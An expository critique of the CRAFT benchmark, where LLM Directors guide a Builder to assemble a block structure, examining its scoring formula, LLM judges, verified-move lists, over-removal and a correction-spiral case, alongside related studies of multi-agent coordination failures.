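Fifteen models took the Director role, and in each game one model played all three Directors. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and seven were proprietary. GPT-4o-mini was always the Builder. Each Director model played 20 games of up to 20 turns, starting from an empty board. On each turn, one to three randomly chosen Directors spoke, one after another. They could read the earlier conversation, but the Builder received only the current turn's messages. The Builder then placed a block, removed one or asked a question.

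The Builder also received a list of up to five verified moves, which are legal moves that the game software has found to make progress toward the target. The software works out every such move, tries each on a copy of the board and lists a sample. The Builder is prompted to pick the listed move that at least one Director seems to be describing, or to ask a question if none fits. Nath and colleagues included the list so that a weak Builder would not obscure differences between the Directors.

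They measure progress as the average of three scores: the share of spaces with the right block, the overlap between the blocks in each stack and the target regardless of order, and the share of the nine stacks with exactly the right set of blocks. For 14 of the 15 models, the reported progress is 0.03 to 0.05 below this average. The difference varies too little to affect comparisons between models much.

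### A formula for three speakers

Nath and colleagues extend Nguyen's formula from one speaker to three Directors who share a single listener model:

P(u₁, u₂, u₃ | z, c) ∝ S₁(u₁) × S₂(u₂) × S₃(u₃) × L(z | u₁, u₂, u₃, c)

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the three messages, z is what the Directors together want to convey, and c is the board and the conversation so far. Each S is the base speaker of one Director, who also has a private view. The three probabilities multiply because the derivation assumes that the Directors choose their words independently once the shared context is fixed. L is the joint listener, which should measure how well the Builder can recover z from all the messages together. The definition is:

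L(z | u₁, u₂, u₃, c) ∝ exp(λ₁R₁(u₁) + λ₂R₂(u₂) + λ₃R₃(u₃))

R₁(u₁) is the reward for the first Director's message, based on the progress it brings from the current board towards the target. The weight λ₁ sets how much that reward counts. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, substituting this definition into the first formula gives:

P(u₁, u₂, u₃ | z, c) ∝ [S₁(u₁) × exp(λ₁R₁(u₁))] × [S₂(u₂) × exp(λ₂R₂(u₂))] × [S₃(u₃) × exp(λ₃R₃(u₃))]

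Nath and colleagues include this step in their proof to confirm that each Director still follows Nguyen's formula. But it also removes the link between Directors that the joint listener was supposed to provide. The reward in each Director's bracket doesn't depend on the other Directors' messages, so each Director's best message is the same whatever the others say.

Suppose the left and far Directors can both see that the bottom block in the far-left corner is small and red. The far Director can also see that a blue block belongs in the middle of the far wall, but the left Director can't. If the left Director has just asked for the red block, the far Director can either repeat that request or ask for the blue block.

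If each request has a reward of 1, λ is 1, and the base speaker assigns both the same probability, then under the formula the far Director repeats the request for the red block half of the time, the same as if the left Director had said nothing. If the request for the red block had a reward of 1.5 instead, the far Director would repeat it 62% of the time.

Now suppose a single reward, R(u₁, u₂, u₃), covers the whole set of messages and counts each useful block once. With each block worth 1 again, two requests for the red block earn 1 in total, and one request for each block earns 2. The far Director's options have weights of e¹ and e², so the request for the blue block becomes 73% likely, or 95% at λ = 3. Raising the red block's reward to 1.5 no longer encourages a second request for it, because the left Director's request has already earned that reward.

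The formula leaves two ways to avoid repetition. A base speaker that has read the left Director's message may choose something else out of habit, though it gets no extra reward for doing so. The other way depends on how one reads the definition of R, which Nath and colleagues describe as the progress attributable to a Director's message. If "attributable" means what the message adds to the others, the second request for the red block gets no reward. But R would then depend on all three messages, and the formula would no longer split into separate brackets.

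The independence assumption has a similar problem. In the game, the Directors speak in sequence, and Nath and colleagues include the other Directors' current messages in each Director's context. The second message therefore depends on the first. A consistent version would multiply the probability of the first message, the probability of the second given the first, and the probability of the third given both.

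A reward for the whole set of messages is also harder to compute. If three Directors each consider 20 candidate messages, separate rewards require 60 evaluations, while a joint reward over every combination requires 8,000. Taking turns avoids most of this work, because each later speaker evaluates only its own 20 candidates alongside the messages already sent.

Whether a joint reward should discourage repetition depends on the listener. In CRAFT, the Builder makes only one move per turn and does not see the messages again on the next turn. Its prompt also tells it to act first on any block or position that two or more Directors agree on. If one Director has asked for the red block, a second Director's request for the blue one may have no effect, while a second request for the red one could decide the move. A reward based on the Builder's next move might therefore favour repetition, while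 one based on how many useful facts reach a listener with a memory would discourage it. A sum of separate rewards can neither favour nor discourage repetition.

Nath and colleagues used the formula to explain why they also evaluated the Directors as a group, not for training or for selecting messages. They wanted to detect cases where every Director speaks well but the messages together fail to identify a correct move. The formula as written cannot represent these cases, because its joint score is high whenever the separate rewards are high.

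They tested only the weights empirically. On turns when the Builder made a verified move, they counted which Directors it named in its explanation. The left, far and right Directors received 33.2%, 35.2% and 31.6% of the credit. These nearly equal shares support using the same λ for all three, but they do not show whether the value of one message depends on the others.

### Judging reasoning, messages and the group

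Nath and colleagues evaluated the Directors' private reasoning separately from their public messages. GPT-4o-mini, the same model that played the Builder, also served as judge, with three sets of questions:

- Private reasoning. Seven questions ask, for example, whether the Director has found a block that is missing from its wall and worked out the right layer and size.
- Individual message. Eight questions ask whether the public message adds something new, draws on what only this Director can see, and is specific enough to carry out.
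- Joint sufficiency. Six questions concern all the messages from a turn. The central one asks whether a rational Builder reading only those messages could select at least one verified move.

The researchers scored a "yes" as 1, a "no" as 0 and an "unclear" as 0.5, and averaged the scores over three runs. They compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with GPT-4o's on a sample of turns instead of running a human evaluation.

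| Judge | Same answer | Agreement beyond chance | Agreement on the ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | 60% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Individual message | 68% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Joint sufficiency | 83% | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Agreement beyond chance is a weighted kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The last column is a rank correlation across the 15 models. Nath and colleagues conclude that the judges preserve the rankings on the questions that matter most to their analysis. The rank correlation of 0.75 supports this for the question about a Director's unique view, but the rankings agreed to a statistically significant degree on only 13 of the 21 questions.

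Agreement between two models from the same company is also weak evidence that either is right. VanderHoeven and colleagues later compared GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as judges of whether Directors had referred to the correct layer. For one specially trained Director, GPT-4.1-mini judged that it had done so 90% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 49%. Small differences between models in judges' scores therefore mean little.

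The joint score may also reflect what the Builder did with the messages, not just whether they were sufficient, because the judge can read the Builder's explanation of its move. Part of the scoring is backwards. When the Builder has not made a verified move, the judge must say whether vague instructions were mainly to blame. A "yes" counts as 1, so blaming the Directors raises their joint score.

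### Which Directors got the structure built

The table shows eight of the 15 Director models, with the scores from each judge.

| Director model | Progress | Private reasoning | Individual message | Joint sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.237 | 0.356 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.631 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.509 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.612 | 0.753 | 0.530 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.492 |
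| DeepSeek-Lite | 0.419 | 0.142 | 0.334 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.312 | 0.937 | 0.787 | 0.481 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.285 | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.444 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.257 | 0.932 | 0.757 | 0.479 |

Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress on average, but Mistral-7B was so close that 20 games are too few to tell which did better, since each average has a standard error of about 0.05. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much further behind. Only 16 of the 300 games ended with a complete structure before the last turn, including four each with Gemini-3-Flash and Mistral-7B.

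On average, the proprietary models scored higher than the open-weight models for private reasoning (0.829 vs. 0.658) and individual messages (0.642 vs. 0.502), but they made less progress (0.387 vs. 0.525). Nath and colleagues conclude that good individual communication is not enough for good coordination, and that the skill that makes the proprietary models better at communicating also hurts their coordination. They argue that Directors who make good use of their own view notice more errors and ask for too many removals.

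The results differ for the central joint-sufficiency question, which is whether the messages would have let a rational Builder identify a verified move. Models that did better on this question made more progress, with a correlation of +0.67 across the 15 models. The overall joint score, which averages all six questions, has a correlation with progress of about −0.14. DeepSeek-Lite had the highest joint score and Gemini-3-Flash the lowest, which is nearly the reverse of what a good measure of sufficiency should produce.

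### Do better communicators coordinate worse?

There is good evidence that individual messages need not predict group success. The stronger claim, that better communication does harm, rests mostly on a comparison between 15 models, and leaving out one model can change the results substantially. The message score correlates with progress at −0.60, but without Gemini-3-Flash the correlation weakens to −0.50 and is no longer statistically significant. The correlation for the private reasoning score strengthens from −0.27 to −0.74 without DeepSeek-Lite.

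The difference in progress between the two groups is also less than twice its standard error if each model counts as one observation. Besides differing in skill, the groups ran with different settings. The open-weight models always wrote their most likely answer, while the proprietary ones sampled with some randomness and had a much larger limit on output length. GPT-4o is a clear exception to the proposed trade-off because it combined good messages with good progress.

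Comparing individual turns is more informative because it shows how success varies within games. If good messages led the Builder into mistakes, message scores should be higher on turns that went wrong. Nath and colleagues found that the scores for private reasoning and individual messages were nearly the same whether or not the Builder made a verified move. This result is better explained by the message score missing what the Builder needs than by good communication causing failure.

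The message judge also gives lower scores to messages that repeat another Director's request, because several of its questions favour new information and details that only one Director can see. Under its prompt, however, the Builder gives priority to requests that two Directors share, so a group that repeats itself could score poorly with the judge and still get a correct move. This mismatch may partly explain why the question about new information has a correlation of −0.62 with progress, the most negative of any judge question in the analysis.

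The evidence on unique views is also mixed. The score for using a Director's unique view correlates with progress at −0.58 across all 15 models, but at +0.31 among the eight open-weight models. Nath and colleagues suggest that these models are not capable enough to turn their unique view into requests for corrections. With only eight models, the positive correlation could easily be chance.

### What the verified moves give away

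The list of verified moves raises a more basic problem, because it gives the Builder information about the target. Every move on the list brings the board closer to the finished structure, so the Builder can make progress on every turn without knowing the whole target.

A Builder that started from an empty board, ignored the Directors and took any listed move on each turn would place a correct block every time. It would never run out of moves before finishing, because the next missing block in the lowest unfinished layer always has the support it needs. Twenty blocks fill at least 20 spaces, and no target has more than 25, so this Builder would get at least 80% of the spaces right. The actual Builder averaged 71.6% in the study's best result, with Gemini-3-Flash as the Directors.

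This is an inference from the published rules, since Nath and colleagues did not test a Builder that ignored the messages. If it is right, every Director model left the Builder worse off than the list alone would have, and the benchmark mostly measures how rarely the messages lead the Builder away from the list. The rate at which the Builder made verified moves correlated with progress at 0.96, which fits this reading.

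The list also contains information that no Director has. Nobody can see the two hidden stacks, so a Director could correctly describe what belongs there only by luck. But the software checks moves against the whole target, so it can offer the Builder the correct blocks for these stacks too.

Vague messages could do well under these rules. "Put a block on the bottom layer" matches almost any listed move at the start of a game, and the Builder can choose freely without making a mistake. A precise message matches one move at most, so a Builder that misreads the position may choose an unlisted move and make an error.

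Even a correct and precise request can be missing from the Builder's list. Suppose a game begins with seven small blocks to place on the bottom layer and nothing in the hidden stacks. All seven placements are correct, but the Builder sees only five of them. If the Director accurately asks for one of the seven, there is a 29% chance that it is not on the list. The prompt tells the Builder to ask a question when this happens, but the Builder did so at most once per Director model in about 400 turns. The human Builder in the opening transcript, by contrast, asked questions throughout.

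DeepSeek-Lite's results are the clearest sign that much of the Builder's success comes from the list. Its reasoning score of 0.142 means the judge rarely found evidence that the model had identified the right block, layer or size. Even so, the Builder made a verified move on 71% of turns when one was available, and progress reached 0.419. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.937 for reasoning, but the Builder made a verified move on only 46% of such turns. DeepSeek-Lite may have reasoned better than its written reasoning suggests, but it also had the second-lowest message score.

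Gemini-3-Flash had the lowest message score and the most progress. On one turn, one of its Directors sent a message that broke off partway and another said nothing. The Builder still chose the correct large blue block and the correct position for one end. The move failed only because the Builder left out the position of the other end. On another turn, a Director asked for a small yellow block, but the Builder tried to place a large one, the size in the verified move. In both cases, the Builder probably took the missing or corrected detail from the list.

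The credit data support the same conclusion. Nath and colleagues looked for cases where the Builder made a verified move and credited a Director whose message was empty, cut off, a near copy of another message or a raw dump of board data. These made up 34% of the credits for DeepSeek-Lite and 21% for Gemini-3-Flash, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1-mini. An empty message could not have told the Builder which block to choose, though some of the near copies may have been useful.

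This does not prove that vagueness caused the good results. The correlation of +0.67 suggests that useful messages did help, although the judge's access to the Builder's explanation weakens that evidence. Excessive requests for removals could produce the same pattern. About 95% of the moves the software prescribed were placements, so a Builder who follows a request to remove a block will usually make a move that was not prescribed. That would hurt precise Directors who focus on errors more than it would hurt vague Directors who ask for the next block.

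To help separate these explanations, the same Builder could play with the same lists but with messages from a different game. If it did as well as before, the original messages had contributed little. Another option is to mix legal but wrong moves into the list, for example five correct moves and five incorrect ones. A Builder choosing at random would then be wrong half the time, and would need to use the messages to do better than that.

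### Stronger Builders and newer models

The original Builder was a small model from 2024, so some failures that look like bad instructions may be cases where the Builder misinterpreted them. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) kept GPT-4.1-mini as the Directors and varied the Builder. It offered up to eight verified moves and started some games with part of the structure already built.

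| Builder | Final progress | Gain during the game | Moves that matched the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% | 47.6 points | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.9% | 46.4 points | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.1% | 28.7 points | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% | 17.0 points | 49.5% |

With the same model giving the instructions, the gain was almost three times as large when the Builder was Claude Sonnet 4.6 as when it was Qwen2.5-7B. In the original study, GPT-4.1-mini was one of the worst Director models. The two studies used different starting boards and lists, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the range within the newer experiment shows how much a result depends on the Builder. A low score in CRAFT is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot instruct a capable partner.

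A stronger Builder might have understood the messages better or relied more on the list, and the scores do not distinguish between these explanations. But even the strongest Builders did not always take listed moves. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 31.7% of the structures within 20 turns. Taking a listed move every turn would have finished any game that started with at least five spaces correctly filled, because at most 20 spaces were left.

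VanderHoeven and colleagues come closest to testing a Builder without Directors. They gave a lone Builder all three views and three verified moves per turn, and it ended with 92% to 93% of the structure correct with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-Luna. Because the Builder could see every wall, the result does not show how well it would have done with only the verified moves.

When they added Directors and replaced the list with a tool for trying out moves, the same three models finished with only 40% to 46%, even though every agent could still see all three views. The drop reflects both having to communicate and losing the list, so it cannot be attributed to the Directors' messages alone.

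## Over-correction and repeated instructions

Nath and colleagues logged every turn as well as the final scores, which don't show how instructions went wrong. In one stretch of a game with Qwen-32B as all three Directors, the Builder attempted the same impossible removal three times. The researchers call this a correction spiral, a run of turns spent on corrections that bring no progress.

The problem was in the middle of the left wall, where a large orange block lay on top of a large blue one. The orange block reached into the far-left corner, where it also sat on a small yellow block. Nothing was on top of the orange block, so the Builder could have removed it in one move. But the Directors kept describing it as part of the bottom layer.

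| Turn | What the Directors asked for | What the Builder did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Left: remove the large orange block from the bottom layer. Far: remove orange from the bottom left corner | Tried to remove the bottom block in the middle of the left wall | Rejected |
| 11 | Far: same removal. Right: confirm a small orange block at the bottom right | Removed a small orange block from the far-right corner | Accepted, progress 0.355 |
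| 12 | Left: same removal. Right: add a small orange block at the bottom right | Placed it in the near-right corner | Accepted, progress 0.386 |
| 13 | Left and far: same removals. Right: confirmed its own wall | Tried the removal from turn 10 | Rejected |
| 14 | Left: same removal. Right: focus on removing that orange block from the bottom layer | Tried it again | Rejected |

The game software rejected the move each time because a bottom block cannot come out from under another one. In a separate list of errors, Nath and colleagues describe turn 15 as another repeat. Throughout, the software's list of verified moves began with a different step, placing a small green block on top of the orange one in the corner.

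The Builder attempted the removal on exactly the three turns when two Directors backed it. When only one did, it turned to the right Director instead. This fits the rule in its prompt to act first on anything two or more Directors agree on. The right Director's support on turn 14 therefore probably decided the move, although that Director's picture showed neither of the stacks involved.

Even the accepted move on turn 11 looks like a misunderstanding. The Director on the right referred to the bottom right of its own wall, which is the near-right corner. The Builder removed a block from the far-right corner, which is the bottom right only from the far Director's side.

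### What each agent could have noticed

The left Director's prompt included the whole current board, with each stack listed from the bottom up. The orange block was second in its stack, so the Director only had to read the list to get the layer right. The prompt's worked analysis may not have helped, because it starts from an empty board and doesn't show how to name a block in an existing stack.

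The far Director could have made the same check in the corner, where the list showed yellow and then orange. The right Director could have made it too, because its prompt contained the same complete board as everyone else's. It could not have known whether the orange block belonged there, but it could have seen that the block was not on the bottom layer. Nath and colleagues describe the right Director as having no visibility of the problem, which is true only of the target.

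The Directors would have had a harder time noticing that the move had failed. They received the current board and the Directors' earlier messages, but apparently weren't told when the software rejected a move or why. If a Director asks for a removal and the block is still there on the next turn, the Builder may have tried and failed, or it may have followed someone else. Both happened within these five turns. Repeating the request makes sense if the Builder followed someone else, but wastes a turn if it tried and failed.

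Qwen-32B also ran without randomness, so it is not surprising that it produced the same message given the same board and nearly the same conversation.

The Builder had the best chance of ending the spiral. Its prompt told it to work out every layer from the current board and never to trust a layer that a Director named. The stack had two blocks, so the orange one was on the second layer. The software was recommending placements, not removals, and in that case the prompt called for a question.

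Another rule in the prompt, never to silently retry a failed move, was impossible for the Builder to follow. The published prompt has no place for the previous turn's result, and the Builder saw only the current turn's messages, so at turn 14 it could not tell that it had been asked before.

### How much the models over-corrected

Over-correction means asking for more removals or changes than the current state requires. Nath and colleagues measure it with the remove gap, the share of turns in which a removal is attempted minus the share in which the game software prescribes one. A positive gap means more removals than the software prescribes, and a negative gap means fewer.

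| Director model | Removal prescribed | Removal attempted | Published gap | Attempted minus prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 6.6% | 54.0% | +0.467 | +0.474 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.0% | 46.2% | +0.388 | +0.422 |
| Qwen-32B | 2.7% | 44.8% | +0.374 | +0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0% | 39.5% | +0.265 | +0.265 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 28.0% | +0.056 | +0.134 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.3% | 19.6% | +0.018 | +0.123 |
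| Llama-8B | 23.2% | 27.7% | +0.080 or −0.057 | +0.045 |
| DeepSeek-Lite | 43.3% | 14.8% | −0.275 | −0.285 |

With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the Directors, about 55% of turns were removals. The published gaps do not always equal the difference between the two rates, and Llama-8B's gap is positive in one table and negative in another. Nath and colleagues may have averaged over turns or games in different ways. The discrepancy makes little difference for the worst models, but Gemini-3-Flash's gap rises from almost zero to 12 points.

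Across the 15 models, the remove gap correlates with progress at −0.78, and the difference between the two rates correlates at −0.69. The share of turns with an attempted removal correlates more strongly, at −0.85, so subtracting the prescribed share makes the measure a worse predictor of progress.

The turn limit explains part of this relationship. A game has 20 turns, and a turn spent on a removal cannot add a block. If 11 turns go to removals, the remaining nine can fill at most 18 of the average target's 23 spaces, even if every block is large and correctly placed.

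The prescribed share is a poor measure of how many removals a board needs. According to the published rules, the software lists the next placement for any stack shorter than its target, even if it already contains a wrong block. It lists a removal only when the stack is too tall, or when it has reached its target height and contains a wrong block.

Suppose the Builder starts a corner stack with a red block where a blue one belongs. If the Director immediately asks the Builder to remove the red block, the Builder can complete the three-layer stack in four more moves, one removal and three placements. The software instead lists the second block, to go on top of the red one, and then the third. It lists a removal only when the stack is full, starting with the correct block on top. Under a literal reading of the rules, this repair never finishes, because removing the top block makes the stack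 short again and the software then lists the same block for placement. The code may avoid this loop.

All seven visible stacks have a target height of three, so the software cannot prescribe a removal from any of them before turn 4. A Director who spots the red block on turn 2 and asks for its removal therefore adds to the remove gap, even though that is the best advice available.

The orange block may be an example. Nath and colleagues trace the spiral to one wrong early placement and treat removing the orange block as the missing step. If they are right, the Directors were right that the block had to be removed and wrong only about its layer. The verified move would have covered the block instead of removing it.

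Another feature of the measure has the opposite effect. The prescribed share averages 15%, although fewer than 5% of prescribed moves were removals, so it seems to count every turn on which the software lists at least one removal. If a Builder removed a block on such a turn when placing one would have been better, the gap would not reflect the mistake.

### Two explanations for the removals

Nath and colleagues propose two ways the Directors' messages could lead to too many removals. In the first, Directors who stress what only they can see ask for early removals, which use up turns that could have gone to building. In the second, the Directors' joint messages don't give the Builder enough information to find a verified move, so the Builder places wrong blocks that later have to be removed.

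They tested the first explanation with a mediation analysis, a method for checking whether the link between a cause and an outcome disappears when a proposed middle step is held constant. The cause was the judge's score for using a unique view, the middle step was the remove gap, and the outcome was progress.

| Predictor of progress | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Use of a unique view | 33.0% |
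| Remove gap | 60.9% |
| Both | 63.3% |

Together, the remove gap and the unique-view score explain only 2.4 points more than the remove gap alone. With the gap held constant, the correlation between unique views and progress weakens from −0.58 to −0.25 and is no longer statistically significant. Nath and colleagues conclude that over-removal fully accounts for the correlation.

With only 15 models, this conclusion is too strong. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining correlation runs from about −0.69 to +0.33, so a large direct effect is still possible. The data also can't show whether the remove gap or low progress came first. The analysis works equally well with low progress as the middle step and the remove gap as the outcome, and the correlation between unique views and the gap then falls from 0.57 to 0.25.

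Low progress could plausibly widen the gap, even if removals did not cause the low progress. The software rarely prescribes removals until stacks are full. A team that builds little will have few full stacks, so most of the removals it attempts will count towards its gap.

Nath and colleagues also report that over-removal is mainly a problem for proprietary models. Among these, they give a correlation of −0.970 between the gap and progress, with a p-value of 0.006. That p-value fits a sample of five models, whereas seven would give about 0.0003. A second p-value in the same analysis also fits five models and not seven. The published gaps and progress scores for all seven models give a correlation of −0.93.

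That correlation is still very strong, but it mostly reflects the difference between Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o, which had small gaps and did well, and the other five models, which had large gaps and did badly. Among those five, the correlation is −0.68, which could easily be chance. Among the eight open-weight models, Nath and colleagues found no significant link between unique views and the gap, or between the gap and progress.

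The timing is another problem for the first explanation. Over-removal by GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite began within the first three turns. Nath and colleagues take this as a sign that these Directors ask for removals proactively instead of reacting to mistakes. A removal request on turn 1 can't come from noticing an error, because the board is empty. On turns 2 and 3, though, there may already be a wrong block to remove.

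The evidence for the second explanation is a correlation of −0.57 between the gap and the judge's answers on whether the messages would let a rational Builder identify a verified move. But if wrong placements later forced the Builder to remove blocks, the software should eventually prescribe those removals too, yet the models with the largest gaps had some of the lowest prescribed rates. These low rates may again be because the models seldom filled a stack, but they mean the gap is badly suited to detecting removals that earlier errors made necessary.

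An experiment could test more directly whether over-removal causes the low scores. The same Directors could play with a Builder that ignores requests to remove a block unless the software lists a removal. If over-removal is the cause, progress should rise. If it is only a symptom of Directors misreading the board, the Builder would make other mistakes instead. The block-by-block record would also show how many of the ignored requests concerned blocks that were in fact wrong.

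### Wrong layers

The deadlock combined a request for removal with a mistake about the layer. Nath and colleagues classified each turn where a verified move was available according to its outcome, and their results suggest that this combination was common.

| Director model | Verified move made | Wrong layer | Large block's second end missing or wrong | Wrong action or position | Wrong colour | Other rejections |
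|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82.3% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Qwen-7B | 81.7% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 6.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.7% | 29.7% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-32B | 45.3% | 30.6% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 25.8% | 4.1% | 13.0% | 10.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 40.1% | 36.5% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 5.6% | 5.8% |

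Wrong-layer errors were the most common type for 13 of the 15 models. The exceptions were Gemini-3-Flash, whose Builder more often left out one end of a large block, and DeepSeek-Lite, whose Builder chose the wrong colour slightly more often.

Across the models, the share of turns with a wrong-layer error correlates at 0.95 with the share with an attempted removal. The two probably often happen in the same move, when the Builder tries to remove a block that has another on top of it. If the attempted-removal rate counts the Builder's moves, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had so few accepted moves that the software must have rejected at least six in ten of its removals. This estimate is uncertain because Nath and colleagues describe the rate in one place as the Builder's actions and in another as what the Directors asked for.

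If this is right, over-correction did harm mostly by wasting turns, not by undoing good work. A Builder that always worked out the layer for itself could then have prevented much of that harm, because many of the rejected moves would have been valid.

Some requests would have failed in any case because they left out a necessary step. On turn 7 of a Qwen-32B game, the far Director asked the Builder to replace a yellow block at the bottom left. A large orange block was on top of it and had to come off first. The Builder tried to remove the yellow block directly, and the software rejected the move.

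Numbering the levels of a stack also caused confusion. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the Directors, one of them asked for a small green block on the "second level" of a stack that already held two blocks. The next free place was on the third level, which is layer 2 in the game because layers are numbered from zero. The Builder took "second level" to mean layer 1, which was occupied. Saying "on top of" the existing blocks would have avoided the problem.

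### Repeating a failure, a partner or finished work

The Builder might have ended the deadlock by asking a question, but it did so on at most 0.3% of turns, whichever model was the Director. It made no recorded move on another 47 turns across all the games, which Nath and colleagues attribute to empty or garbled messages from the Directors.

The prompt gave the Builder little reason to ask questions. Besides the rule about agreement, it included a rule to follow the most specific instruction if all three Directors disagreed, so the Builder could settle almost any conflict without asking. It is also unclear whether a question would have reached anyone, because Nath and colleagues describe the Directors' history as consisting of the Directors' own messages. Still, asking during the deadlock would have done no worse, since a rejected move used up a turn just as a question would have.

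Without questions from the listener, the Directors had little basis for choosing which instructions to repeat. Repetition took at least three forms, some more harmful than others.

- **Reissuing a failed instruction.** The orange block is the clearest case, and each attempt wasted a whole turn. Nath and colleagues do not count how often this happened. The wrong-layer rates give no exact answer either, because they include first attempts.
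- **Copying.** On turn 8 of one game, DeepSeek-Lite's left and right Directors both asked for a large orange block across the middle and right of the far wall. The Builder placed a small orange block where the software wanted a small blue one. Nath and colleagues count near copies only together with empty, cut-off and garbled messages, so there is no separate figure.
- **Describing finished work.** On turn 13 of the deadlock, the right Director confirmed its own wall, where the Builder had placed the small orange block one turn earlier. The message gave the Builder nothing to do while the other two Directors repeated their mistake.

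DeepSeek-Lite's Directors were probably repeating the worked example in their prompt, not copying each other. On turn 1 of a game, two of them asked for a large orange block across the middle and right of "my bottom layer". Neither the left nor the right Director can see the middle of the far wall, so neither had a picture showing both ends of that block. But the worked example in every Director's prompt asks for a large orange block in exactly that place, with the same coordinates, and its model answer is almost identical to their request. Repeating the example would also explain why the judge so rarely found sound reasoning in the model's private notes.

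The Builder gives priority to requests that two Directors share, so a mistaken request does more harm when a second Director repeats it. On turn 14, the right Director gave the mistaken request about the orange block more weight by repeating it, without adding any information.

The judge models disagreed too often to give a reliable count of requests for finished work. Two questions address such requests: whether a Director's reasoning avoids blocks already in place, and whether its message avoids an instruction that the Builder has already carried out. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o gave the same answer 55% of the time on the first question and 57% on the second, with agreement beyond chance of 0.15 and 0.18. On the second question, they also did not reliably agree on which models did better. Comparing each request with the board automatically would probably work better than asking a model.

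### The same failures outside the block game

CRAFT's missing feedback and odd list of moves could have caused some of these failures, so it matters whether they also occur elsewhere. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in seven popular frameworks for running teams of agents. They developed 14 categories from a close study of 150 traces, which are logs of complete runs. The published version of the paper comes with a dataset of more than 1,600 labelled traces.

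One of their examples resembles the deadlock. An agent knew what form of username a service required but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing. The case combines withheld information, a missing question and a repeated step, which are separate categories.

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the same categories to three small open models, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The models had to pool private facts, connect information from separate documents or solve math problems.

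The two sets of figures look very different because Cemri and colleagues report each failure's share of all the failure labels they assigned, whereas Chen and colleagues report the share of conversations with each failure. Chen and colleagues' conversations averaged 3.29 types of failure each, so their figures can be converted to shares of failure labels.

| Failure | Cemri and colleagues, share of labels | Chen and colleagues, share of labels | Chen and colleagues, share of conversations |
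|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 15.7% | 26% | 85.1% |
| Going ahead without clarification | 6.8% | 11% | 36.4% |
| Withheld information | 0.8% | 6% | 18.5% |

All three failures occurred in both studies, in the same order of frequency. The models, tasks and judges all differed, so the results do not show that the failures have become more common since 2025. Some of the repetition in the newer study probably comes from its format. On two of the three tasks, four agents each had to speak five times in a fixed order, whether or not they had anything new to say.

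Withheld information is almost certainly more common than these labels suggest. Chen and colleagues checked which private facts the agents mentioned in the task about pooling facts. Qwen3-8B's agents stated 68.5% of them, Qwen3-4B's 24.5% and Gemma-3-4B's 9.9%. The check looks for matching words and may miss paraphrases, but its results are hard to reconcile with the judge's labels, which marked withheld information in fewer than a fifth of conversations. Withheld information is harder to detect than repetition because the transcript has to be compared with what the agent could have said.

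Repeated steps may also do less harm than their frequency suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied Cemri and colleagues' categories to agents that carry out investigations and, with Gemini-3-Flash, found repeated steps in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem. Chen and colleagues' results also fit this view, because their training improved every model's average score on every task, yet 85.6% of conversations still contained repeated steps.

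Successful groups differ from failed ones more clearly in whether they correct their errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which teams of open-weight models ended with the wrong answer, and compared them with 500 successful ones.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
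| Failed recovery or correction | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Persistent wrong framing means a group holds on to a mistaken view of the problem. The Qwen-32B Directors did this when they treated "bottom layer" as settled and argued only for the removal. Agreeing too early also made the agents 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction as in comparable debates.

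The difference in failed recovery is partly a matter of definition, since a debate that ends with the wrong answer has not recovered. The annotators of the successful debates also did not know the outcome, whereas the labels for the failed debates seem to come from summaries written with knowledge of the failure. But a general bias against failed debates would also have raised their rate of reasoning errors, and that rate was the same in both groups.

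Pitre and colleagues found more recovery failures in teams whose agents all ran the same model than in mixed teams. They suggest that agents running the same model share blind spots and so don't challenge wrong assumptions. CRAFT always used one model for all three Directors, which may be why the left and far Directors made the same mistake about the orange block from different sides of the table.

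## How listeners fill in incomplete instructions

The Builder in the orange-block deadlock could have worked out the right layer from the board, whatever the Directors called it. Listeners often have to infer details like this because speakers leave out what seems obvious to them. An instruction is underspecified when it omits a detail the listener needs. A correct guess avoids a clarifying question, but a wrong one can take several turns to undo.

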